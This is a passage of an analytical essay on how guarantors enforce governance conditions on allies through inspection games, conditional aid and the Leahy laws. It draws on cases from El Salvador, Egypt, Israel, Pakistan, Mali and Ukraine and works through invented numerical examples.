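A partner that keeps inspectors out probably has something to hide, but it may not be misrule. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that states so rarely agree to limit their weapons because of a trade-off in monitoring. Inspectors need enough access to be sure a state is complying, but the same access can show an enemy where and how to attack it. If no level of access is both sufficient and safe, the states cannot reach an agreement even if both would honour it.

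One case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where United Nations inspectors wanted to find out whether the government still had banned weapons. The security services that had concealed the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, so inspectors who studied the concealment also learned about his protection. American newspapers later reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on those services. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and the targets included some of the services' buildings.

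Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, found a reason for secrecy that would remain even if inspections revealed only whether a state was armed. In their model, a big power may attack a small one that might be trying to acquire advanced weapons. Inspections are always accurate and cost very little, but the small power may still refuse them because uncertainty about whether it is armed may deter an attack.

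The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a war does 10 units of harm to the small power if it has no advanced weapons and 2 if it has them. A weapons programme costs 1.6 units and succeeds half of the time. There is a 50% chance that the big power's leader is a dove who will never attack, a 20% chance of a hawk who will attack in any case, and a 30% chance of an opportunist who will attack only if the small power lacks advanced weapons.

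| | Chance of attack if unarmed | Chance of attack if armed | Small power's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors reveal everything | 50% | 20% | 4.3 |
| No inspections | 40% | 40% | 4.0 |

With inspections, a small power that does not try to arm expects to lose 5. If it starts a programme, it expects to lose only 4.3, including the cost of the programme, because visible weapons deter opportunists. It therefore always tries to arm.

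Without inspections, hidden weapons cannot deter anyone. They help only if an attack comes, when they save the small power 8. A programme that works half of the time is therefore worth its cost of 1.6 only if the chance of attack is above 40%. If the small power never tried to arm, every opportunist would attack and the chance would be 50%, so it would want weapons. If it always tried to arm, enough opportunists would hold back that the programme would not be worth its cost. In equilibrium, it tries to arm only some of the time, some opportunists hold back, and the chance of attack is 40%. The small power does slightly better than it would with inspections and is less likely to build weapons.

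This explains why an unarmed state prefers doubt. The doubt lasts only if some armed states also refuse inspectors. If they all proved their strength, everyone would conclude that states without inspectors were unarmed. In the model, an armed state can have reason to refuse because a few leaders are reckless and might share their weapons with terrorists, and no inspection can identify these leaders. If only a reckless leader would be expected to show off weapons, a normal leader who did so might invite the attack the weapons were meant to prevent.

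In Baliga and Sjöström's model, secrecy can hurt both the small power and its opponent, because some opportunists will attack a state that turns out to be armed, when both sides would have been better off if the attacker had known. The model also has an outcome in which everyone expects disclosure and the small power provides it. Baliga and Sjöström cite Saddam Hussein as a leader who chose to keep others uncertain. When he told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, he refused a suggestion to remove all uncertainty about it, apparently because he thought the truth would encourage his enemies.

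A guarantor is not planning to attack its partner, so these models do not apply to it directly. But its inspectors' findings may leak, and it may have to publish some of them to justify its decisions to its parliament. An adversary could use information about which units disobey orders, which generals distrust the president, and how many soldiers exist only on paper. A well-governed partner with a weak army might reasonably withhold this information.

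A partner that refuses inspection may be well or badly governed. Suppose that 70% of partners are well governed, and that 30% of these refuse inspection, compared with 80% of the badly governed ones. Then 47% of the partners that refuse are well governed. If the guarantor treats every refusal as a failure, it will turn away many well-governed partners. If it accepts security concerns as a reason to refuse, badly governed partners will give the same reason.

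Narrower access can let outsiders verify some facts without exposing military secrets. Under the New START treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. Similarly, court records of soldiers' trials or the dates of parliamentary votes give an invader little help. The real chain of command in a crisis is much more sensitive, and it is also what the guarantor most wants to know. A partner therefore has less excuse for withholding court records than for keeping inspectors out of its command bunker.

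The table sets out what each kind of check can establish.

| What the guarantor checks | Best method | What a pass proves | What a pass does not prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Unannounced counts by serial number | The partner still has the items | Who commands the troops that hold them, or how they will use them |
| Money | Audits, and matching payrolls to real soldiers | The payments reached the right people | What the partner did with its own money |
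| Laws and institutions | Reading the laws alongside court and parliamentary records | Someone has the formal power to stop or punish abuses | That officials obey, or that anyone uses the power |
| Elections | Randomly assigned observers, with long-term monitoring of courts and the media | Officials counted votes fairly where observers were present | That voting was fair elsewhere, or that the winner controls the army |
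| Control of force and punishment of abuses | Expert ratings, checked against countable events such as trials of soldiers | Informed outsiders see officials mostly following the rules | That there is no secret chain of command or unreported killing |
| Intentions and future conduct | Past behaviour, especially when it was costly | The rulers have behaved well so far | That they or their successors will continue to |

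## Whether the guarantor will inspect and withdraw

Inspections take money and effort, and a guarantor that finds a violation has to decide whether to withdraw its support. In the models so far, the guarantor always inspected and always withdrew the guarantee from a partner that failed. Real guarantors often do not inspect, or they find a violation and continue their support anyway.

### The inspection game

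Mathematicians worked out games of this kind in the 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing how to police limits on nuclear tests. In a simple version, the partner's rulers choose whether to violate a governance condition, and the guarantor chooses at the same time whether to inspect. A violation is worth g to the rulers. If an inspection catches them, they keep g but lose the guarantee, which is worth V to them. An inspection lowers the guarantor's payoff by m and uncovers a violation with probability d. The guarantor gains h by catching a violator and withdrawing, compared with letting the violation pass.

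Let g = 2, V = 10, d = 0.5, m = 1 and h = 8. The table leaves out the damage that a violation does to the guarantor, which is the same whether or not it inspects.

| | The partner complies | The partner violates |
|---|---|---|
| The guarantor inspects | Guarantor −1, partner 0 | Guarantor 3, partner −3 |
| The guarantor does not inspect | Guarantor 0, partner 0 | Guarantor 0, partner 2 |

If the guarantor always inspected, the partner would comply, and the guarantor would lose 1 on each inspection and find nothing. If the guarantor then stopped inspecting, the partner would violate, and inspection would be worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, neither side can predict what the other will do.

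Suppose the guarantor inspects with probability q. A violation is then worth g − qdV to the partner, which is zero when

q = g/(dV) = 2/(0.5 × 10) = 40%.

Below that rate the partner would always violate, and above it never. (This is the earlier incentive inequality again, since a violator keeps the guarantee with probability 1 − qd.) Suppose the partner violates with probability v. An inspection is then worth vdh − m to the guarantor, which is zero when

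v = m/(dh) = 1/(0.5 × 8) = 25%.

Each side's rate depends on the other side's payoffs. Doubling V to 20 halves the inspection rate to 20% but leaves violations at 25%, because the guarantor responds to the heavier penalty by checking less. The political scientist George Tsebelis used this reasoning in 1989 to argue that harsher punishments do not reduce crime. The argument holds only if inspectors can freely adjust how often they check. An inspectorate with a fixed staff and timetable would keep checking as often, so a heavier penalty would deter violations. In the game, violations fall if inspections become less costly or more accurate, or if the guarantor gains more from catching a violation. Halving the cost of an inspection halves the violation rate to 12.5%.

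A guarantor that could bind itself to inspect slightly more than 40% of the time would face no violations, at an average cost of about 0.4. It would then have to keep paying for inspections that never found anything, and each year its finance ministry would have a good argument for stopping them. A legislature can try to prevent that by making inspection compulsory.

Some violations are so hard to detect that no inspection rate would deter them. Even if the guarantor inspects every time, a violator loses only dV on average, so the threat fails whenever d is below g/V, which is 20% here. If d is 15%, the partner would violate because it gains 2 and expects to lose only 1.5. The guarantor would still inspect every time, because its expected gain of 1.2 exceeds the cost of 1. If d is 10%, the partner would still violate and the guarantor would stop inspecting. A secret chain of command may well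 be this hard to detect, unlike a law that parliament has published.

The guarantor's stake in withdrawal matters just as much. Even when the guarantor is sure that the partner is violating, inspection is worthwhile only if h is above m/d, which is 2 here.

| Guarantor's gain from catching a violator (h) | Inspection rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40% | 25% |
| 4 | 40% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 40% | 80% |
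| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| −2 | 0 | 100% |

When h is 1, catching violators is still worth something to the guarantor, but less than the cost of inspecting. When h is zero or negative, the guarantor gains nothing by withdrawing, so it would not inspect even if inspections were free and perfectly accurate.

### Donors who pay after broken conditions

The economist James Buchanan's 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma* describes a donor whose threat to withhold help is not credible. The donor most wants to help a recipient that makes an effort, but would rather help an idle recipient than refuse. Suppose the donor gets 4 from helping a recipient that makes an effort, 3 from helping one that does not, 2 from refusing one that makes an effort and 1 from refusing one that does not. The recipient gets 4 from help without effort, 3 from help with effort, 2 from effort without help and 1 from neither. If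 the donor could commit to helping only after effort, the recipient would make the effort, because it would get 3 instead of 1. But once the recipient has made no effort, the donor gets 3 by helping and only 1 by refusing, so it helps. The recipient can predict this, so it makes no effort and gets 4.

Refusing help reduces this donor's payoff by 2, as in the last row of the table. Buchanan's donor can see exactly what the recipient is doing, so better monitoring would change nothing. Buchanan suggested handing the decision to an agent instructed to be strict, which works only if the donor does not overrule the agent.

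Development aid has the longest record of this problem. According to the economist Paul Collier, Kenya received World Bank money for the same agricultural reform four times in 15 years and reversed the reform after each payment. David Dollar and Jakob Svensson examined the bank's lending in return for economic reform between 1980 and 1995 and counted about a third of the programmes as failures. Other researchers found that borrowers completed 14 of 30 International Monetary Fund programmes from 1974 to 1984. Recipients often break conditions, but some governments may have reformed only because of the conditions.

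Svensson (2003), in *Why conditional aid does not work and what can be done about it*, attributes part of conditional aid's failure to how donors budget. A donor commits money to each country in advance and makes payment depend on reform. When the country fails to reform, the money has no other use, and the officials in charge of it are under pressure to spend it. Svensson proposed committing the money to a group of countries and dividing it afterwards by relative performance. If two countries share a fund of 10 and one breaks its promises, the donor can give 7 or 8 to the other. Withholding money from the first country then has a benefit, which means a higher h in the inspection game.

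Svensson (2006), in *The institutional economics of foreign aid*, argues that taxpayers and beneficiaries live in different countries, which blocks the usual feedback on performance, and that no one is accountable for whether aid works. An official can therefore lose by enforcing a condition even when the donor country would gain, because reporting a violation creates paperwork and a quarrel with the recipient's embassy, while overlooking it may have no consequences for the official.

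A guarantor can move weapons and money between partners, as Svensson proposed. In September 2026 the Trump administration moved $52 million in military financing from Slovakia, North Macedonia, Tunisia and Iraq to Panama, Peru, Ecuador and Colombia, according to The Korea Times' *US shifts Europe, Mideast military aid to Trump-aligned nations* (2026). The State Department said the reason was a focus on the Western Hemisphere, so the decision rewarded location rather than performance. A promise to fight is harder to move, because no better-governed country elsewhere can replace a partner that controls a strait or borders the adversary.

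### Partners who keep the threat alive

Withdrawal is hardest for a guarantor while the partner faces a serious threat, and the partner has some control over how long the threat lasts. Bapat (2011), in *Transnational Terrorism, US Military Aid, and the Incentive to Misrepresent*, models governments that receive American military aid because terrorists operate on their territory. If the aid will end when the terrorists are gone, the government has little reason to defeat them quickly.

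Suppose a government receives aid worth 10 a year and an insurgency costs it 6 a year. It is better off by 4 than it would be with neither. To make victory attractive, the guarantor would have to keep paying at least 4 a year afterward, and it would have to convince a government that expects to lose its aid that the payments will continue. The guarantor also struggles to tell a government that cannot win from one that does not want to, because both will report hard fighting and ask for more equipment.

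In Bapat's model, aid can still serve an American purpose, because a host that wants to keep the aid is less willing to make a deal with the terrorists. A guarantor might knowingly pay for an endless war because it prefers that to a settlement.

Political Violence at a Glance's *Security Aid and the Counterterrorism Racket* (2015) contrasts Indonesia and Yemen. The United States increased security aid to Yemen after the 2000 terrorist attack on the warship USS Cole there, and to Indonesia after the 2002 attack in Bali. It also helped create a special force in each country. By 2015 Indonesia's democratic government had virtually eliminated transnational terrorism from its territory, while al-Qaeda's regional branch controlled much of southern Yemen. Yemen was also far poorer and in the middle of a civil war, so the contrast is weak evidence that its rulers had held back. But it does suggest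 that the incentive Bapat describes does not stop every government from eliminating terrorism on its territory.

### Conditions on aid to El Salvador and Egypt

*Influencing Clients in Counterinsurgency* (Ladwig, 2016) argues that strict conditions on aid were crucial to American influence over El Salvador during its civil war of 1979–92. American policy changed several times during the war, so Ladwig could compare conditional with unconditional support in the same country and against the same enemy.

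President Carter tied aid to El Salvador to reform, while President Reagan's administration at first relied on generous support. By 1983 the Reagan administration had to accept that this was failing, as Ladwig explains in Good Authority's interview *The U.S. needs a new approach to counterinsurgency* (2016). At the end of that year, Vice President George H. W. Bush went on a secret mission to El Salvador and told its leaders which reforms they had to make to keep receiving aid. Political reforms followed, and José Napoleón Duarte won the 1984 presidential election.

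Ladwig's later book also covers the Philippines and South Vietnam. According to an NDU Press review (2018), these governments almost always complied when the United States attached conditions and never did when it only offered inducements. However, American officials may have attached conditions mainly to demands they expected a government to meet. All three governments were also fighting insurgents and had few other sources of help, so V was unusually high.

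Other episodes from El Salvador fit the inspection game better than they fit a simple rule that conditions work. Carter suspended aid in December 1980 after Salvadoran guardsmen murdered four American churchwomen, but restored military aid within six weeks, when guerrillas launched a major offensive. From 1982 Congress required Reagan to certify every six months that the Salvadoran government was making progress on human rights. He signed the first certificate the day after American newspapers reported that a US-trained battalion had massacred hundreds of villagers at El Mozote, and he signed the later ones too. The wording left the judgement to a president who did not want to withdraw. Congress had more success when it held back 30% of military aid until a court reached a verdict in the churchwomen's case, because everyone could see whether that condition had been met and it did not depend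 on Reagan's certification. In May 1984 a jury convicted five guardsmen.

The reforms did not end the abuses or win the war. In 1989 soldiers from the battalion responsible for El Mozote murdered six Jesuit priests, their housekeeper and her daughter. War on the Rocks argues that the war had reached an impasse by the mid-1980s, and that local and international developments largely unrelated to the military campaign broke the impasse.

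CSIS (2016) compares such cases by how vulnerable each side would be to a break. It classes both sides as highly vulnerable in El Salvador, where the results were mixed. In Egypt between 2011 and 2013, only the donor, the United States, was vulnerable. In terms of the game, the United States had little to gain from withdrawing (a low h), and Egypt had little to lose (a low V).

Egypt receives about $1.3 billion a year in American military aid, part of which depends on human rights conditions that the secretary of state can waive. The United States held back tanks, aircraft and hundreds of millions of dollars after Egypt's army removed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, in 2013. The Biden administration withheld part of the aid several times, then released all of it in 2024, when Egypt was helping to mediate in Gaza. In September 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio waived the conditions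 on $320 million because of Egypt's "helpful role" during the American war with Iran, according to The Times of Israel's *US waives human right conditions for over $300M in military aid*. The Associated Press's *Rubio waives human rights restrictions to release $320 million in military aid* (2026) describes such waivers as routine under both parties. Egypt's rulers can reasonably conclude that being useful in the next crisis will do more to keep the aid coming than releasing prisoners would.

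### The Leahy laws

The Leahy laws, named after former senator Patrick Leahy, are Congress's most systematic attempt to make the executive inspect its partners and withdraw support. They date from the 1990s and forbid American assistance to any foreign military or police unit if there is credible information that it has committed a gross violation of human rights, such as torture or extrajudicial killing. One law covers the State Department and the other covers the Pentagon.

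GAO's *Human Rights* describes how the United States vets recipients of aid. The American embassy checks the records of a unit or person due to receive aid, and analysts in Washington usually check them again. If they find credible evidence of a gross human rights violation, the unit cannot receive the aid. The State Department can make an exception when the foreign government is "taking effective steps" to bring those responsible to justice. The Pentagon can make one if the government has taken all necessary corrective steps, or in humanitarian or national security emergencies.

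According to NepYork's *U.S. Reports Low Rejection Rate in FY 2024 Security Aid Vetting*, U.S. officials completed 227,571 vetting cases in the 2024 fiscal year. They approved 222,358, rejected 96 on human rights grounds, or about one in 2,400, and suspended 1,383 for further human rights checks. Lax vetting would produce a low rejection rate, but embassies may also avoid nominating units that they expect to fail, and some commanders may behave better because of the law, so the rate alone does not show whether the vetting is lax.

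In *Transparency in the Leahy Laws*, Keith and Uppal counted 113 banned units that the State Department had named publicly by May 2025. Many were local police stations in Central America and the Caribbean, while few or none were from Israel, Egypt, Jordan or the Philippines. Former officials told them that thousands of units were ineligible. The public list omits suspended units, as well as banned units in Israel, Egypt, Jordan and Ukraine, four countries whose aid the United States cannot trace to particular recipients in advance.

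For those four countries, the State Department reviews allegations continuously and has to give each government a list of units that may not receive American aid. By February 2025 it had barred 11 units in Ukraine, nine in Jordan and three in Egypt, according to GAO. Keith and Uppal infer that it had never barred an Israeli unit.

A ban can also fail to stop aid to abusive forces. Keith and Uppal describe a Salvadoran police unit that carried out extrajudicial killings in 2017 but reportedly kept receiving American aid until the government disbanded it in 2018. Several of its officers moved to a new unit, which the United States also supported.

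Israel is the main test of whether the law restricts aid to an important partner. In April 2024 the State Department found that five Israeli units had committed gross violations. It said four had already remedied them, and it kept the fifth eligible during talks with the Israeli government, then later cleared it too. In September 2025 the department's inspector general completed a classified report on how the law worked for untraceable aid. According to a letter from Senator Van Hollen's office (2025), which cites the Washington Post, the inspector general found "many hundreds" of potential violations by Israeli units in Gaza that would take years to review. A version of the report became public in 2026, and McBrien (2026), in *Newly Public IG Report Sheds Light on Biden Administration Arms Transfers*, puts the backlog at more than 12 years.

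The review process for Israel involves more senior officials and takes longer than the process for other countries. Israel National News, also relaying the Washington Post, reports that one official's objection can stop aid to other countries, while a finding against an Israeli unit needs the agreement of a working group. Suppose four officials each have a 70% chance of finding the evidence against a guilty unit credible, and they judge independently. At least one will find it credible 99% of the time, but all four will do so only 24% of the time. The same evidence therefore leads to far fewer bans when all four must agree, which amounts to lowering d.

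Charles Blaha, who led two offices in the State Department's human rights bureau before retiring in 2023, calls this an unlawful exception in *Inspector General Report Shows State Department’s Unlawful “Israel Exception” to the Leahy Law* (2026). L'Antidiplomatico's *Aiuti militari Usa a Israele* summarises his argument. Blaha says opponents of enforcement raised political objections with no legal relevance, and that Antony Blinken, the secretary of state under Biden, refused to apply the law for fear of harming ceasefire talks. The department has said only that cases are under investigation or review. The inspector general's findings also point to neglect. The department had not given staff full guidance on untraceable aid, and nearly half of its overseas posts had not answered the yearly question of whether their host country received any. Such neglect would weaken the law for every partner,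 but it less easily explains the special procedure.

Rules that depended on the president alone have not lasted. In 2024 the Biden administration required partners to give written assurances that they would obey international humanitarian law. GAO found that the State Department accepted 66 of the 67 assurances it received and had not finished reviewing the last when President Trump cancelled the requirement in February 2025. The department paused no arms transfers because of the requirement. By December 2024, officials had also received 617 reports of civilian harm involving American weapons, but had not finished investigating any report they considered credible.

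The Leahy laws are still in force, but less Israeli aid may fall under them in future. KPBS's *What Trump meant when he said the US is cutting aid* (2026) describes a plan, which Congress was considering in November 2026, to move American support for Israel from State Department aid to Pentagon procurement and joint projects. Critics expect this to reduce scrutiny. The Leahy laws restrict assistance, so a purchase or a joint venture might not trigger them. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, has also said he wants to reduce American financing to zero, which would leave Israel with less to lose from conditions on that money.

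### Ukraine's reversal in July 2025

Ukraine set up two independent anti-corruption bodies after its 2014 revolution, partly to satisfy Western donors. The National Anti-Corruption Bureau (NABU) investigates senior officials, and the Specialized Anti-Corruption Prosecutor's Office (SAPO) takes the cases to court. On 21 July 2025 the security service and other prosecutors searched the homes of NABU staff, saying they were looking for Russian agents and other offenders. The next day parliament passed a law, with 263 votes in favour, that put both bodies under the prosecutor general, whom the president nominates. The law let the prosecutor general read NABU's files, instruct its detectives and transfer its cases to other agencies. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed it that evening.

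Zelensky said the two bodies had to be cleared of Russian influence. Critics thought he was protecting his circle, since NABU had accused a deputy prime minister of corruption a month earlier. Crowds gathered in Kyiv, Lviv and other cities within hours, in the first large protests against the government since the 2022 invasion.

European leaders also reacted at once. Marta Kos, the EU commissioner for enlargement, called the law a serious step back, and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, asked Zelensky for an explanation. The EU was partway through paying Ukraine up to €50 billion through the Ukraine Facility, a programme that requires respect for the rule of law, and Ukraine's membership application depended on fighting corruption. Zelensky promised a new bill on 23 July and sent it to parliament the next day. On 31 July parliament restored the independence of both bodies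 by 331 votes to none, and Zelensky signed the new law the same day.

On 25 July the Commission said it would pay about €3 billion of a €4.5 billion instalment, because Ukraine had completed only 13 of the 16 reforms due. One of the missing reforms was the appointment of judges to the anti-corruption court. Officials said the decision had nothing to do with the new law, and Zelensky had already sent parliament a bill to undo that law. The money withheld that day therefore did not cause the reversal, although fear of losing much more may have.

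The protests probably explain the speed of the reversal. European governments had often pressed Kyiv on corruption with slower results. For example, despite their repeated complaints, SAPO went without a permanent head for about seven months after a selection panel chose one in December 2021. European pressure may have mattered more for the content of the new law, since a government worried only about crowds could have offered a compromise and waited for them to go home. The two pressures reinforced each other, because many protesters wanted EU membership and feared that the original law would ruin their chance of joining. One case is not enough to determine how much each contributed.

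Conditions for enforcement were unusually good. Parliament had published the law, so the EU was almost certain to notice it. The EU could delay a payment without weakening Ukraine's front line, and no European government threatened to stop sending weapons. The episode is good evidence that a funder can defend an existing institution against an open attack. It provides little evidence about whether a guarantor would withdraw military protection, or would notice a president quietly undermining the same bodies.

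NABU and SAPO used their independence. In November 2025 they announced an investigation into kickbacks worth about $100 million involving the state nuclear company, and named a former business partner of Zelensky's as a suspect. Two ministers lost their posts, and the president's chief of staff, Andriy Yermak, resigned after detectives searched his home. In January 2026 the two bodies accused the opposition leader Yulia Tymoshenko of offering bribes to members of parliament, which she denies. In February NABU detained the former energy minister Herman Halushchenko as he tried to leave the country. In hindsight, the rulers therefore seem to have had a lot to gain from controlling NABU. The EU also has more money at stake. Its leaders agreed in December 2025 to lend Ukraine €90 billion over two years, and the following month the Commission proposed tying payments to continued progress against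 corruption.

### The case against withdrawing

Some guarantors fail to withdraw out of weakness or habit, but others have good reasons. Withdrawal may expose civilians to an invasion because of what their rulers did. It also helps the adversary and may drive the partner to a protector that does not ask how it governs.

The danger to civilians is greatest when the partner is already at war. In March 2025 the United States paused military aid and intelligence-sharing with Ukraine for about a week, after a public quarrel between Trump and Zelensky. Ukraine soon accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, so the pressure worked. But Russian forces were retaking ground in Russia's Kursk region at the time, and Ukrainian officers said that losing American intelligence made the defence harder. Trump's demand concerned negotiations, not how Ukraine was governed. A guarantor that does not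 mind withdrawing can make credible threats, but it can use them for any purpose.

The prospect of another patron weakens a condition even if the partner never switches. If a rival offers protection worth 6 to rulers who value the original guarantee at 10, they lose only 4 when the guarantor leaves. In the inspection game, the guarantor then has to inspect 100% of the time to deter violations, up from 40%. If the rival offers any more, even constant inspection won't deter them. Egypt improved its position in this way after 2013 by buying fighter aircraft from France and Russia.

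Pakistan shows how much a guarantor can lose by enforcing a condition late. A 1985 American law made aid depend on the president certifying each year that Pakistan did not have a nuclear weapon. Presidents Reagan and Bush certified this while Pakistan was helping to fight Soviet troops in Afghanistan. Bush stopped in 1990, the year after those troops left. The United States cut off military aid and kept 28 fighter aircraft that Pakistan had ordered. Pakistan continued its nuclear programme, drew closer to China and tested its weapons in 1998. The United States had enforced the condition only once it no longer needed Pakistan. By then the programme was too advanced to stop easily, and Pakistani officers had learned that the United States enforced its conditions when it was convenient.

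Mali is a stronger warning about who may replace a guarantor that withdraws. France suspended joint operations with the Malian army in June 2021, after the country's second coup in nine months, and announced that it would reduce its forces in the region. The junta brought in Russia's Wagner Group, a mercenary company, at the end of that year. In March 2022 Malian troops and foreign fighters killed at least 500 people in the town of Moura, according to United Nations investigators. The junta might have hired Wagner anyway, because Wagner did not ask for elections. But France had lost most of its ability to restrain the army by the time of the massacre.

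These objections are weakest where the partner's forces are the main danger to civilians. In El Salvador in the early 1980s, more aid did not obviously protect a population whose army and death squads did most of the killing. Much also depends on whom the public blames. Ukrainians who feared losing European support protested against their own government, but in Mali, crowds in the capital demonstrated against France, and the pressure made it easier for the junta to replace its guarantor.

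## Guarantees that are partly conditional

A guarantor that would never abandon a partner may still be willing to cut part of its support. Some guarantees keep the promise of defence unconditional and attach conditions to something smaller, such as money or the permitted uses of a weapon. Others put a time limit on the promise or let someone else judge the partner.

### A fixed core with conditional extras

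In this design the partner keeps a core of aid regardless of how it governs, and gets extras only if it passes the governance test. In the crisis game, the adversary with a war cost of 0.5 stops making threats once promised aid exceeds about 0.657. If the core is 0.7, a threat is worth −0.03 to that adversary even when the partner has just failed the test, compared with 0.46 against a partner with no aid. The adversary therefore has much less to gain by forging documents or arming a militia to make the partner fail. A core below the threshold would embolden the partner without deterring the adversary, and so make war more likely.

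The extras have to supply the incentive to govern well. Rulers who fail the test lose only the extras, so what matters is how much the extras are worth to them (E):

E ≥ g/(s − f).

If misrule is worth 2 to the rulers, the extras must be worth at least 2/0.5 = 4 to them under the good test (s = 0.9, f = 0.4) and at least 2/0.1 = 20 under the poor test (s = 0.7, f = 0.6). These values cannot be added to the core, because the crisis game measures aid on a different scale, as a fraction of what the two sides are disputing.

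The drawback of this design is that the guarantor continues to protect badly governed partners. Suppose the core accounts for half the benefit of protecting a well-governed partner and half the harm of protecting a bad one. With the good test and a 70% chance that the partner is well governed, the package is worth 3.5 to the guarantor, halfway between an open-ended guarantee (2.5) and a fully conditional one (4.5). But a fully conditional guarantee mistakenly leaves 7% of partners unprotected. If each mistake does the guarantor an extra 14 or so in harm, perhaps because the partner is invaded, the core-and-extras package is better.

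The guarantor cannot always separate the core from the extras. Some adversaries would make threats however much money the partner received, and only the guarantor's troops can help deter them. If the troops are an extra, the guarantor withdraws them when the partner fails a test, and nothing in the core can replace them. Air-defence missiles and warnings of incoming attacks raise the same difficulty. Rulers may value them more than anything else the guarantor provides, so withholding them is tempting but dangerous. The design works better when rulers also want something that the front line does not need, as Ukraine's rulers did when they reversed their anti-corruption law with EU money and membership at stake.

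A guarantor loses less by withholding a payment than by abandoning a partner, so the threat to withhold is easier to believe. But the rulers also lose less. In the inspection game, where an inspection catches half of violations, extras worth 4 deter misrule only if the guarantor inspects every time. When the whole guarantee, worth 10, was at stake, inspecting 40% of the time was enough.

### Conditions on use

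A guarantor can restrict how a partner uses particular weapons or intelligence without setting conditions on how the partner is governed. It might forbid the partner to fire missiles beyond a certain line. To check compliance, it has to find out where the missiles landed, which is much easier than finding out who really commands the army. Satellites can photograph a damaged building, and missile fragments may carry serial numbers. The guarantor will learn less about uses that leave no trace, such as driving a jeep past an embassy to intimidate the staff.

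A partner can evade a condition on the use of donated weapons by substituting its own. If it may not fire donated missiles at a certain target, it can fire its own missiles there and use the donated ones elsewhere. The guarantor can prevent this by making all its support depend on what the partner attacks, but that gives the guarantor a say in the partner's whole campaign.

The United States may have tried this with Ukraine. The Kyiv Independent's *Trump's Ukraine negotiators face bipartisan pushback during closed-door Senate briefing* (2026) reports, from unnamed sources, that in October 2026 Washington threatened to cut intelligence-sharing and weapons deliveries if Ukraine kept striking Russian oil refineries. Anyone could see whether Ukraine was complying. But the threat put the core at risk, because it applied to support that Ukraine needed for its defence. Ukraine also temporarily lost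 American intelligence on Russian missile launches that month, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio blamed a software fault. In November the Pentagon official Elbridge Colby said that Ukraine's deep strikes were not stopping the Russian advance. The British defence secretary, John Healey, replied that allies should not tell Ukraine how to fight its war, according to Fakti.bg's *Kushner Proposes Guarantees for Ukraine, but No Automatic Protection*.

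Conditions on use do little about misrule at home. A president can respect every limit on targets while stealing from the defence budget.

### Graduated assistance

With a single pass mark, a small mistake in a partner's rating can remove all the extras that depend on it. In the earlier example, slightly stricter experts lowered a partner's rating from 0.62 to 0.57, below the pass mark of 0.60. If extras worth 10 depended on that rating, the partner would lose them all. The guarantor could instead provide no extras at 0.50, the full amount at 0.70, and a proportionate amount in between. The partner's extras would then fall only from 6 to 3.5. It would also have a reason to keep improving, because each additional 0.01 would add 0.5 to its extras. However, a partner just below the old pass mark would have less reason to make the one reform that would have raised it above that mark.

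A sliding scale also requires the guarantor to measure how well a partner governs, and the available ratings may not be precise enough. The likely range for the partner rated 0.62 was 0.55 to 0.69, so rating error alone could put its extras anywhere between 2.5 and 9.5. A few broad steps might reflect this imprecision better than a continuous scale, although a partner could still narrowly miss the cutoff for a step.

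The guarantor should not reduce the core of a partner's guarantee in steps, because some intermediate levels of protection make war more likely.

Small penalties are easier to impose than large ones, but also easier to waive or absorb. A government that wants to take over the courts can replace one judge at a time and lose a little aid each time. The guarantor can limit this by counting earlier violations when it sets the next penalty.

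### Fixed terms with renewal

A promise with a fixed term ends unless someone renews it, whereas a guarantor that wants to end an open-ended promise has to decide to end it and defend that decision. With a fixed term, the guarantor does not have to verify the partner's governance along the way, and it can review years of conduct when the term ends.

The review may be too far away to influence the partner's rulers. Suppose renewal is worth 10 to them and they value a benefit 10% less for each year of waiting. With the good test, governing well adds 5 to the value they expect from the review. Fifteen years before the review, that gain is worth only about 1 to them, so they would not give up misrule worth 2. They would start governing well only about eight years before the review, even if the review counted old misrule as heavily as recent misrule. Rulers who expected to lose office before then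 might never start.

An adversary can also wait for the guarantee to expire. If the guarantor holds its review several years before then, a partner that fails it will at least have time to build up its forces or find another protector. Shorter terms make the review matter more to rulers, but they also shorten the adversary's wait.

### Outside judges and time to put things right

Guarantors sometimes overlook violations that would be inconvenient to punish, as Reagan did when he certified El Salvador's progress on human rights. A third party with no stake in the alliance might be stricter. It would need as much access as the guarantor's inspectors, and the guarantor and the partner would have to agree on the judges.

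The voting rule matters as much as the judges' accuracy. If three independent judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority verdict will be right about 90% of the time. If the verdict must be unanimous and one judge answers to the accused side, the panel will never find against that side. The problem is worse if the adversary has a seat on the panel. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Support, tolerate, reject* argues that Russia will accept guarantees for Ukraine only if it can veto decisions on what counts as a breach and how to respond. Even a fair panel cannot make a government send troops or stop a payment, so the guarantor still has to act on the verdict.

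A cure period gives a partner that has violated a condition time to fix the problem before it loses anything. The guarantor has to identify the violation precisely and then check the repair. This works well for a bad law or a vacant post in an anti-corruption court, but less well for killings, because the government can only prosecute the killers and compensate the families.

In the simplest case, nobody reforms and the guarantor repeats the test. If the errors in the two tests are independent, the good test's pass rate for well-governed partners rises from 90% to 99%, but the false-pass rate rises from 40% to 64%. The gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.35, so the extras needed to discourage misrule worth 2 rise from 4 to about 5.7. For a fully conditional guarantee, the value to the guarantor falls from 4.5 to 4.05, but the share of partners that wrongly fail drops from 7% to 0.7%. Repeating the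 test is therefore worthwhile if each wrongful failure reduces that value by an extra 7 or more.

A cure period will do better than this if it leads some badly governed partners to reform, but worse if the second test repeats the first test's mistake, such as blaming the government for a militia it does not control. The guarantor has to keep protecting the partner during the cure period, or the adversary could attack before it ends. The guarantor should eventually stop granting cure periods to a partner that keeps repeating and repairing the same violation.

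### Promises that others can check afterwards

A condition is easier to enforce if everyone can see afterwards whether the parties kept to it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study such promises, which they call ex post verifiable commitments, in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*.

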